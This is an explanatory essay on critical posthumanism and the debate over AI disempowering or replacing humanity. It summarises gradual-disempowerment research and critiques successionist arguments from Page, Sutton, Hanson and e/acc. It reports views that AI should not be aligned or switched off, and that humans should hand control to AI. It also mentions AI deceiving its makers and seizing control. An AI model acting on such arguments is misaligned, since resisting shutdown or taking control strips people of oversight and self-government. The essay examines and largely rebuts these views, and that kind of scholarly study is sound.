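# Critical posthumanism and the case against human disempowerment by AI

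## What critical posthumanism rejects, and the charge it faces

Critical posthumanism is a body of theory that criticises humanism and its picture of the human, without aiming to go beyond the human species. It took shape in literary studies, philosophy and feminist theory from the 1980s onwards. Its best-known writers are Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles, Cary Wolfe and Rosi Braidotti, although Haraway has distanced herself from the label. They deny that humans are a superior kind of being, set apart from animals, machines and the rest of nature. Companies are now trying to build AI systems more capable than people, and some critics argue that if people hold no special rank, a critical posthumanist has no reason to object when AI systems take over from humans.

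The quarrel is hard to follow, partly because several of its main words have more than one meaning. "Posthumanism" is the worst of them.

### Humanism and its critics

Humanism is the tradition that gives human beings, their reason and their dignity a central place in thought and ethics. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter describes it as a worldview in which humans share a universal nature and have exceptional status and value. Two other ideas often accompany it. Anthropocentrism means judging everything else by human interests or from the human point of view. Human exceptionalism is the claim that humans differ in kind from all other beings and therefore rank above them.

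A person can hold one of these ideas without the other. A farmer who judges a river only by what it does for his crops and his neighbours is anthropocentric, but he may have no theory about how humans differ from fish. A believer who thinks humans alone have immortal souls is an exceptionalist, but she may conclude that this status obliges people to put other creatures' needs before their own comfort.

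The critique of humanism is older than the word "posthumanism". Herbrechter (2024), in *Un Learning to Be Human*, traces it to the poststructuralists, a loose group of mostly French thinkers including Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. They objected to humanism's claim to speak for everyone, its suppression of differences between people and its idea that each person has a fixed, essential identity. On his account, critical posthumanism continues this critique and makes it more radical.

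Feminist and postcolonial critics gave the complaint its moral force. They argued that "Man" had always been a particular sort of person, and that many people had never counted as fully human by his standard. Aristotle held that the higher should govern the lower, and he used this principle to justify the rule of soul over body, men over women, masters over slaves and humans over tame animals. Colonial rulers later treated whole peoples as not yet rational enough to govern themselves. Even reformers kept part of the ranking. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in the 1790s that women possess reason as men do, but she did not question the assumption that reason lifts humans above the "brute creation". Ecological critics attacked that assumption too, because it made forests and animals into raw material for those ranked above them. All these critics thought the exclusions followed from the ranking itself,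 so admitting a few more groups to the top would not be enough.

Braidotti opens *The Posthuman* (2013) with this figure, in a passage on the "classical ideal of 'Man'" that Gomel quotes in *The End of Humanism*. Gomel is a hostile reader, but she identifies a real difference between generations. The earlier antihumanists mostly attacked humanism, and posthumanists try to build a new ethics on the results.

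### Four things that "decentering the human" can mean

Decentering the human means giving up the central place that humanists assign to humans. A writer may do this in describing the world, in claiming knowledge, in ethics or in politics.

As a description, decentering is the claim that humans live entangled with other beings and became what they are through them. Gut bacteria, a common example, break down food that human cells cannot digest, and it is not obvious where the person ends and the bacteria begin. Herbrechter writes in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that bodies have "fuzzy edges" at this level. But he also argues that a body has to be distinct from its surroundings to some extent, or there could be no individual life that experiences itself as such.

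Many posthumanists extend the description from bodies to actions. In their view, called distributed agency, networks of people, organisms and devices produce actions, rather than separate individuals. When a driver follows a navigation system around a traffic jam, these theorists would attribute the turn to the driver, the software, the satellites and the other cars together.

Decentering can also be a claim about knowledge, that the human point of view is one among several and provides no neutral standard for judging the others. In the mirror test, for example, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and watch whether the animal uses a mirror to find it. Dogs generally fail. A researcher who infers that dogs have no sense of themselves has assumed that self-recognition must work through sight, an assumption that suits humans far better than dogs, which rely heavily on smell.

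In ethics, decentering humans means that other beings also have moral standing, so their interests count in their own right. A government planning a dam would then have to weigh the effects on the river's otters for the otters' sake, not only for the sake of people who enjoy watching them. Herbrechter wants decisions to serve as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman, an aim he calls multispecies justice. The moral claim does not depend on posthumanist theory. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that an animal's capacity to suffer matters more than its inability to reason, and later philosophers coined "speciesism" for giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.

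The political claim is that humans should not rule alone. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person and gave it two guardians to act in its name, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The law came from Māori tradition rather than academic theory, and both guardians are human. It is still a modest example of what the claim asks for, because officials now have to deal with someone whose job is to defend the river. Bolder versions of the claim would give nonhuman beings or machines a share in the decisions themselves.

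A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A microbiologist can believe everything above about gut bacteria and still think that only human interests matter. An animal-rights advocate can give a hen's pain the same weight as a child's and still want humans to make all the laws, because hens are unable to make laws.

### Two senses of "posthumanism"

Herbrechter separates two meanings of "posthumanism" by asking what the "post" attaches to. If it attaches to "human", posthumanism is a discourse about the posthuman, meaning whoever or whatever comes after the human. If it attaches to "humanism", posthumanism is a discourse that comes after humanism and examines that tradition and its idea of the human. He sometimes marks the difference with hyphens, writing "post-human-ism" for the first and "post-humanism" for the second. A book about uploading minds to computers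 is an example of post-human-ism. A book about how Aristotle's ranking survives in modern ideas of intelligence would be post-humanism, even if it never mentioned computers. Herbrechter and his collaborator Ivan Callus have argued for a "posthumanism without technology".

In Herbrechter's view, much of what people popularly call posthumanism is transhumanism, the movement for using technology to enhance humans, possibly until they are no longer human. Transhumanists treat the posthuman as a state to reach, while most critical posthumanists use it as a figure to think with and to remind people how little they agree about what being human means. Braidotti's use is more personal. On Herbrechter's reading, she speaks for those whom humanists never considered "fully" human, and who may therefore already be posthuman in a political sense unrelated to technology.

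In *Critical Posthumanism Ten Years On*, Herbrechter (2024) gives the word "critical" two functions. It stands for openness to how radical technological and cultural change may be, and for continuity with earlier critics of humanism, some of whom were themselves from the humanist tradition. He does not want to discard that tradition, and elsewhere he lists careful reading, writing and the study of language among the humanist practices that it would be short-sighted to abandon.

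Not every scholar sorts the terms as Herbrechter does. Rose (2024) finds "nothing particularly posthuman" in the philosophical attacks on the idea of a universal human subject that descend from Marx, Nietzsche and Freud. For Rose, posthumanism is distinguished by its concern with technology and the possibility that technology will transform human biology. This nearly reverses Herbrechter's emphasis, so readers cannot tell which sense an author has in mind just because the book comes from a university. Herbrechter calls the situation a "conceptual mess".

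Journalism and commentary about AI mostly use the post-human-ist meaning. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* uses "digital posthumans" for people who have uploaded their minds, on the ground that they would differ enough from biological humans to form a new species. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, puts transhumanism and posthumanism under a single heading, as "underlying narratives", and JP2 Radio's *magnifica humanitas a readers guide* presents them to Catholic readers as "technological philosophies". Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes a Silicon Valley movement whose members want "posthumanity" to replace the biological species. These uses have little to do with Haraway's companion animals or Braidotti's critique of "Man".

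Torres objects to another label, "successionism", which refers to the view that AI systems should, or may rightly, take over from humanity, even if humans die out. Torres argues that the term hides a larger group who reject such AI heirs and want the posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings, themselves included. Both groups look forward to descendants or heirs beyond humanity, and the press uses "posthuman" for both.

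This usage contributes to the dispute over critical posthumanism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which reports on successionists, calls for "a new humanism" to stop them. Readers who learn from such articles that posthumanists want nonhuman heirs and that humanists oppose them will naturally assume that a professor who criticises humanism is an ally of the successionists.

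The suspicion rests on more than a confusion of names, however. In his version of accelerationism, the philosopher Nick Land welcomes the runaway growth of technology and capitalism, up to and including an artificial superintelligence that brings about human extinction. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a report in the advocacy outlet Science and Culture Today on an essay about Land, traces this outlook to a denial that humans are exceptional. The report criticizes accelerationism, not critical posthumanism, but critical posthumanists make a similar-sounding denial. In *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which Meilaender, Haught and colleagues discuss in *Commonweal*, the critic Adam Kirsch similarly argues that radical environmentalists, who condemn technology, and transhumanists, who embrace it, both welcome the end of humanity's reign.

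### Disempowerment, replacement and extinction

"Taking over" can mean several things, and a person might accept one of them and dread another.

Human disempowerment is the lasting or permanent loss of humans' ability to influence what happens to them and their societies. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expects this to happen. He told her that once superintelligence arrives, he can see no other future than permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. Under such an AI, people could be healthy, safe and well fed but have no say in how things go.

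Replacement means AI systems taking humanity's place, with humans extinct or no longer mattering to the course of events. The forum post *why i am not a successionist* describes an analogous case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Although the llamas are better than the chimpanzees, the post contrasts their takeover with human evolution, in which the successors of earlier apes were the apes' own descendants. One can therefore favour a future of altered human descendants and still oppose replacement by something that humans merely made.

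Whether the llamas' virtue makes up for the loss of the chimpanzees is a separate question. Philosophers use "replaceability" to mean that creating a being with as much value fully makes up for losing another. Someone can believe that replacement will happen without believing that it would make up for any loss.

Humanity could go extinct without a successor, as it would if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow. AI could also cause this kind of extinction. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", his phrase left open whether anything worth calling a successor would remain.

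The border between disempowerment and replacement is blurred. Humans who live on but no longer influence events have suffered both, whereas the man in Teslo's story hopes for an AI that governs for the benefit of the people it rules. Public statements often don't distinguish the two. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Many readers concluded that Musk wanted machines to replace the human species, but his sentence is also compatible with disempowerment. Torres (2026) discusses the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* under the heading "Replacement or Disempowerment?".

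### The charge

The argument against critical posthumanism concerns disempowerment, and it has four steps.

1. Objecting to human disempowerment requires a reason to favour human control.
2. Only human exceptionalism supplies such a reason.
3. Critical posthumanists reject human exceptionalism.
4. So critical posthumanists cannot object to human disempowerment.

The thought behind (1) is that someone who objects to rule by AI has to explain why humans in particular should keep control, and that disliking the prospect is not enough. This is harder to explain in Teslo's story because the AI is benevolent, so the objector cannot simply point to cruelty or neglect.

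The usual support for (2) is a view about where human rights come from. Mind Matters' *Will AI shatter human exceptionalism?* (2019) quotes the lawyer and author Wesley J. Smith on this view. Western moral philosophy, Smith writes, holds that each of us has natural rights "solely and merely because we are human". If that is the whole basis of a person's claim to govern her own life, then anyone who denies that being human carries a special rank has given up that basis and has no grounds for refusing control to a more capable machine. Smith had transhumanists in mind, however, and the step in the argument goes further than his statement because it rules out any other reason for human control.

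Herbrechter's account of his project supports (3). He criticizes humanism for its "exclusivity" and hubris, by which he means its habit of defining humans as exceptional by nature and radically different from animals and technological objects. He does not criticize its cultural, moral and scientific achievements.

The "cannot" in (4) is about justification. A critic can make the argument without supposing that critical posthumanists want machines in charge. Herbrechter, for example, wants AI to assist people, not replace them. The critic's charge is that he has given up the only premise that could justify wanting this.

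## The case for preventing human disempowerment by AI

According to step (2) of the charge, only human exceptionalism gives anyone a reason to want humans in control. A fair test is to examine the reasons given by the people who argue hardest for human control. Recent writers on the subject mostly start from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe, a powerful system deceives its makers and seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower loss of control, in which no AI system rebels and each may do exactly what its owner asked.

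### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument begins with the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. Kulveit and colleagues call such a system "aligned" to the extent that it gives humans what they want, and they leave open whether an aligned system is also just. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and ideas need believers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no one has seen a society without it.

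Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee whenever she likes because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she also earns a living. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, workers lose that income, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but an accountant still has to decide which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both. Managers would then face pressure to hand over decisions too, since a firm that waits for human approval will lose business to one that does not. The decline might not be visible at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists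 Korinek and Suh, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do everything.

In culture, too, people are an unintended safeguard. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, such an ideology could keep spreading without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small precedent. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot met an emotional and sometimes hostile character named Sydney. They posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

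The argument about the state is easier to follow because history offers a comparison. Rulers have long needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need made states more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues also trace mass schooling and wider political rights to it. Governments that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay little tax participate less in politics.

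Suppose that AI companies come to produce most of a country's output. Revenue from income tax on wages shrinks, so the government taxes AI profits instead. It can afford to pay everyone a basic income, and may do so. But a better-educated population no longer brings in more revenue, and a general strike no longer threatens the budget, so the government risks less than it used to by ignoring its voters. Redistribution has dealt with the economic problem by making people depend on the state's goodwill for their income, just as the state has less reason to show it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Revolt, the traditional last resort, may also fail, because a government with automated police and weapons would no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

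David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later made the historical point more strongly in an interview with Wiblin. He called liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because states competing with one another needed educated, free citizens.

The comparison with oil states supports this less than it may seem to. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while they have leverage can outlast some loss of it. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay tax and serve in its army, and no oil state shows what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

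Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture and government cannot be relied on to restrain the market, because the market also shapes them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public opinion, and AI companies already have reasons to resist regulation. Countries also compete with each other, so a government that insists on human control may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each AI system obey its owner, since every system could follow its instructions faithfully while competition among owners pushed people out. They suggest taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But they regard limits on AI influence as stopgaps, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment.

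Kulveit and colleagues foresee a range of outcomes. People might be richer than they are today, but their preferences would have less and less effect on what the economy produced. Or AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction.

### When the loss is permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and much of the alarm depends on that claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. They could meet both conditions while healthy and prosperous. Delegating work to AI, however extensively, does not meet the definition if people can still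 challenge decisions, change the goals and take the work back.

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep present influence apart from the prospect of recovery. *H* stands for how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people keep their influence or recover it, given some hazardous process *F*, such as the change in the tax base described above. If *E* is the permanent loss of influence, then

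*P*(*E* | *F*) = 1 − *Q*.

Nobody has measured either quantity, but the notation helps show how they can diverge. In a country under emergency rule, *H* may be low while *Q* stays high, because the constitution and the opposition survive. In a rich democracy whose officials follow AI advice they no longer understand, *H* may look high while *Q* falls.

By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that humans would lose influence than that the loss would be permanent. Their case for permanence rests largely on strikes, votes and revolts ceasing to work as threats, which depends in part on how capable and loyal automated security forces turn out to be. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even a long disruption does not prove recovery impossible. They also concede that the verdict is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose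 interests count. A theorist of distributed agency would add that people have always shared their influence with their tools. Even when Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as an existential catastrophe, they assume that humanity's prospects end with the species, and they note that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification.

It is also hard to tell how far the process has already gone. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. That share would not show whether people had been disempowered or had only deferred to AI, a distinction drawn in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models. A patient who follows a chatbot's sound advice about her medicine has deferred without losing anything. She is worse off if the advice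 distorts her view of reality or leads her to value judgements that are not really her own. According to the study, competition connects such cases to the larger scenario. If teams of people and AI systems outperform people working alone, they may take over important work even when their output expresses values that people on their own would not have expressed.

### Losing the ability to decide

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a danger that would remain even if AI acted in everyone's best interests. If it gave better advice than people could give themselves about what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, ignoring it would look foolish, so people would stop making such decisions and gradually lose the skill. Institutions would also come to prefer the AI's decisions to human ones. Krook compares the result to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal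 arrangement in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them.

This is another reason disempowerment could be permanent. The people Krook describes may no longer know how to govern themselves, and could not take back control even if the AI offered it. The citizens in the tax example still know how, but have lost the power to insist on it.

He holds that no reward could make up for this. He compares the case to that of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that slaves were happy, and replies that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. This reply is needlessly risky because it seems to make the wrong of slavery depend on how slaves feel. Krook's better argument uses the idea of domination from political philosophy, which holds that a free person is not "subject to the arbitrary power of another". A slave with a kind master still lives at the master's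 discretion, so he is unfree even if he is happy.

Krook does appeal to human superiority. He calls autonomy essential to being human and writes that people without it would become "something lesser". Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he explains that humans can want different desires, as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and that acting on such wishes makes them freer than animals. But his argument holds without the comparison to animals. If biologists discovered that chimpanzees also try to change their desires, a woman whose guardian ran her life against her will would still have lost just as much.

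### Would people let it happen?

The fullest recent reply is *Why do we need social singularity?* by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). He objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, companies automate, gain influence and use it to automate further, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He regards this as technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

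People also react to what they expect, which may differ from what is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could similarly produce mass movements and countermovements, or lead some countries to adopt AI much more slowly than others. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people bring about because they anticipate advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

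Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and explain why each may lose its force. But their explanation applies mainly to a late stage, when employers and governments no longer need people. They say less about the years before, when people who see the danger can still stop production or vote out a government. This early power to resist is a good reason to doubt that a smooth slide is the most likely outcome. It offers less comfort, since Jedlička expects major social conflict instead, and a successful movement in one country would not stop that country's rivals.

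The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* similarly discusses whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop, whereas falling wages and governments ignoring voters should give years of warning. It is less certain that people would heed the warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity to mask the early stages, and people rarely organise against changes that raise their incomes.

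### What would be bad about it

The same post questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. According to the post, humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, an aligned AI might handle many challenges better, and "it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI." Teslo reports that the blogger Scott Alexander takes a bolder view. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction, with an instruction such as "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

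To answer Alexander, the case against disempowerment has to include some harms that benevolence does not remove.

| Harm | Who describes it | Does the argument appeal to human superiority? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, possibly of everyone | Kulveit and colleagues; Sienicki and Sienicki | No |
| Suffering, as people can no longer afford necessities | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| Domination, even by a kind ruler | Krook | No; it appeals to freedom from arbitrary power |
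| Lost self-government, as votes and protests stop having any effect | Kulveit and colleagues; Teslo | No |
| Lost ability to decide for oneself | Krook | Yes, in the comparison with animals, but it does not need to |
| Closed futures, as humanity can never pursue what it would have chosen | Kulveit and colleagues; Sienicki and Sienicki | Not openly; it depends on why humanity's potential matters |

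A person can fear death, hunger and tyranny for herself and her neighbours without believing that humans rank above other animals. So step (2) is already doubtful, at least as a claim about the reasons people actually give.

Kulveit and colleagues do, however, judge every system by whether it satisfies what humans want, and they do not defend that choice. This standard is anthropocentric, and a critic can reasonably ask why human wants should be the measure, or what moral grounds there are for human survival. But it isn't exceptionalist, just as the farmer wasn't being exceptionalist when he judged the river by his crops.

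Kulveit and colleagues write that people in an AI-run economy might live "much like cattle in an industrial farm", with food and shelter from systems that they neither understand nor influence. This comparison may shock a reader for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. She may think such treatment is fit for cattle but insulting to humans, in which case the comparison does rely on human superiority. Or she may think the treatment is bad for whoever receives it. Someone who already objects to factory farming for the cattle's sake can object to being treated that way herself without assuming that humans are superior.

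### Schuster and Woods against existential risk

The idea of closed futures comes from the study of existential risk, a field that critics in the humanities have attacked for some time. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, one of whom wrote his dissertation under Cary Wolfe, wrote a short critique of the field, *Calamity Theory* (2021). In its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they discuss a 2002 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

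Under this definition genocide is not an existential risk, because the rest of humanity survives. Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods find this callous. They also think it fails on its own terms, because the perpetrators of a genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which sounds very much like a permanent loss of human potential. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration.

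In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods also criticize how Bostrom treats intelligence. They draw on the theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that he makes it the standard for judging all life. People who considered themselves more intelligent have a long history of violence against those they ranked below them, and Bostrom does not reflect on it. His standard also protects humans only for a time, since he counts it as a failure if humanity never develops into something posthuman. Schuster and Woods therefore describe his anthropocentrism as temporary. They add that researchers who want machines to share human values seldom ask how well humans have aligned their own values with those of other animals.

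If Schuster and Woods are right about Bostrom, the charge against critical posthumanists applies at least as well to some people who warn about AI. Anyone who values humans mainly as carriers of intelligence will struggle to explain why a more intelligent AI should not take over.

A defender of the case can point out that the study of existential risk has changed. Schuster and Woods concede that most of its scholars have moved towards the broader category of "global catastrophic risks". In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, they add that many people in the field no longer work with Bostrom's extreme model. This answer is only partial, since Kulveit and colleagues and Sienicki and Sienicki still call disempowerment existential because of what it would do to humanity's potential. It would be simpler for the defender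 to give up the appeal to potential. Death, deprivation, domination and the loss of self-government are reason enough to resist disempowerment, and none of them requires ranking beings by intelligence. She can also think extinction worse than any single genocide, because it would destroy every people at once, without treating genocide as minor.

She can also say that gradual disempowerment is more like colonial rule than an asteroid strike. Kulveit and colleagues make a related comparison to Indigenous artists in North America, many of whom have better tools and wider audiences than ever before while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. A human culture surrounded by a much larger machine culture might be in the same position. On this view, a people can survive and still suffer a terrible loss, which is close to what Schuster and Woods accuse Bostrom of overlooking.

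The defender of human control has less to offer on animals. An economy that gave humans everything they wanted might treat hens as badly as the present one does, and the case for human control gives no reason to expect better. She can at least reply that Schuster and Woods's own remedies depend on human influence over events. They hope to reduce risk through consultation, consent and participation, with solidarity extending to animals, and people who had lost all influence could not practise any of this.

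## The successionist case for AI as humanity's heir

Some people in and around the AI industry, called AI successionists, think it would be wrong to keep humans in control permanently. According to Sigal Samuel's definition in Vox, which Torres quotes, they believe that AI systems could become morally better than people, so they object to restraining these systems and even to aligning them with human values.

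If the charge against critical posthumanism is right, giving up human exceptionalism leads people to successionism. Successionists do make some claims that a critical posthumanist might make, such as that nothing about the human species is sacred. But they have at least four separate arguments for AI heirs, and a person can reject human superiority while still ranking beings by intelligence, as humanists long did. The question for each argument is how much it relies on rejecting human superiority and how much on keeping that ranking.

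### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The best-known quarrel on the subject took place between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk at a birthday party for Musk in 2015. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, traces the story to a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. According to Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon and not carbon. Musk later told the television host Tucker Carlson that he accepted the label.

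To extend the word "speciesist" from animals to machines, Page has to assume that machines can feel. Pigs can suffer, but nobody knows whether machines can. If machines feel nothing, preferring people to them isn't a prejudice.

If machines do come to have feelings and interests, Page would be right that silicon is no reason to discount them. But he wanted people to go beyond equal consideration and let digital minds succeed humanity. Equal consideration does not require this. A stranger's children count for as much as one's own, but that gives them no claim to one's house. Opponents of speciesism would also have to count the interests of any humans the machines displaced, just as they count the interests of orangutans when loggers clear a forest.

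### Descent

The oldest of the four arguments compares AI systems to children. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared humans to ageing parents who fade away once their children have left to seek their fortunes. He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, after which they would no longer need the society that had built them. In an article a year later, which Torres quotes in Truthdig, he cheerfully concluded that humanity had at most a hundred years left and suggested ways to hasten its end.

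The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, compares AI systems to children when he argues against people who want to be able to switch them off. According to Landymore, he asked the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they raise their children among police, courts and other adults who can stop them, and no child grows up able to overpower everyone else at once.

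Moravec uses "children" as a metaphor, but the economist Robin Hanson says that he himself means "descendants" literally. His argument in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* is roughly as follows.

1. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it causes, whether or not they carry its DNA.
2. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even different ones.
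3. Future AI systems will inherit nearly everything they can from human culture, so they will be humanity's descendants.
4. So people should indulge AI systems and not treat them as rivals.

Premise (1) uses a broad sense of "descendant". Hanson accepts that a person who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has descendants in this sense, as does a novelist whose book leads others to write similar ones. He thinks most such lineages have little value, because they share few features with whoever started them or because they soon end, as rolling pebbles and even nuclear chain reactions do. The descendants he considers most worth indulging inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants and can spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AI systems to fit this description unusually well. In his view, culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands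 of years, and DNA was only a temporary way of encoding what people pass on.

Readers objected in the comments that few biologists would accept this use of "descendant", and that people love particular human beings, not descendants as such. The second objection is stronger. Premise (2) is plausible because animals look after their offspring, but Hanson defines "descendant" broadly enough to include novels and pebbles. He gives no evidence that indulgence extends that far, and authors rarely indulge their imitators.

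Even if evolved creatures do behave as Hanson says, it does not follow that people should. Evolution has produced many habits that nobody wants to copy. Male lions, for example, often kill the cubs when they take over a pride. Hanson needs a goal to get from what evolved creatures do to what people ought to do, and he supplies one when he values a lineage by how far it extends one's influence on the universe. That may give someone who wants above all to influence the distant future a reason to favour AI heirs, but it gives no such reason to someone who wants her grandchildren to live decently on Earth.

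Hanson's own criteria also weigh against replacement. He counts it against a lineage if it hurts other descendants, and AI systems that drove humanity extinct would wipe out all of humanity's biological descendants. He says that future AI systems are descendants and not coexisting rivals, but once people have built them, they will exist alongside humans and need some of the same land and energy. By premise (2), people should then be wary of them.

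The philosopher John Danaher defends a related but milder view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that such offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after people now alive have died. A person can accept this and build AI heirs without thinking that they should replace her.

Like critics of human exceptionalism, Hanson believes that a lineage can continue beyond one species. He keeps rather little of the old ranking by intelligence. A dull machine that carried on human culture would count as a descendant just as a clever one would, although his preference for heirs that spread widely favours the powerful. His argument is still surprisingly human-centred, because it values AI systems for coming from us and resembling us. Under his rule, people would owe no indulgence to an equally admirable machine built on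 another planet and should treat it as a rival.

### Cosmic direction

Sutton also makes a larger argument from the history of the universe, which he divides into four ages in talks and interviews. Dust gathered into stars, stars gave rise to planets, and at least one planet produced living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work. In the fourth age, the important things are designed, so their makers understand them and can change them deliberately. Sutton thinks people should be proud to have begun the transition to this age.

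Sutton also thinks nobody can prevent succession to AI. He argues that there is no government that speaks for all of humanity and could enforce a common policy, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence" (quoted by Torres in Truthdig).

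Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, appeals to thermodynamics. He leads effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible whose name recalls Nick Land's accelerationism. Its founding notes draw on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an external energy source tends to arrange itself, as it does in living things, to absorb and dissipate more energy. On the e/acc view, a civilisation that spreads through space and uses ever more energy continues this tendency. Verdon doubts that humans can spread through space themselves, because their bodies are badly suited to other planets. He expects "some other form of life" to do so, and has said that he is working on moving consciousness into inorganic matter.

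E/acc supporters disagree about the place of humans in this vision. One issue of the movement's newsletter says the movement does not want to get rid of humans and lists human flourishing among its core values. Another says the outlook is not "human-centric" and that consciousness is good as long as it flourishes. Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing, though some may be sincere. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, writes of machines that work for humanity.

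If England is right, he has described how matter behaves, but it doesn't follow that people should try to dissipate more energy. They will obey the laws of physics whatever they choose to do. For example, the fact that a wildfire dissipates energy much faster than the forest it burns is not a reason to start one.

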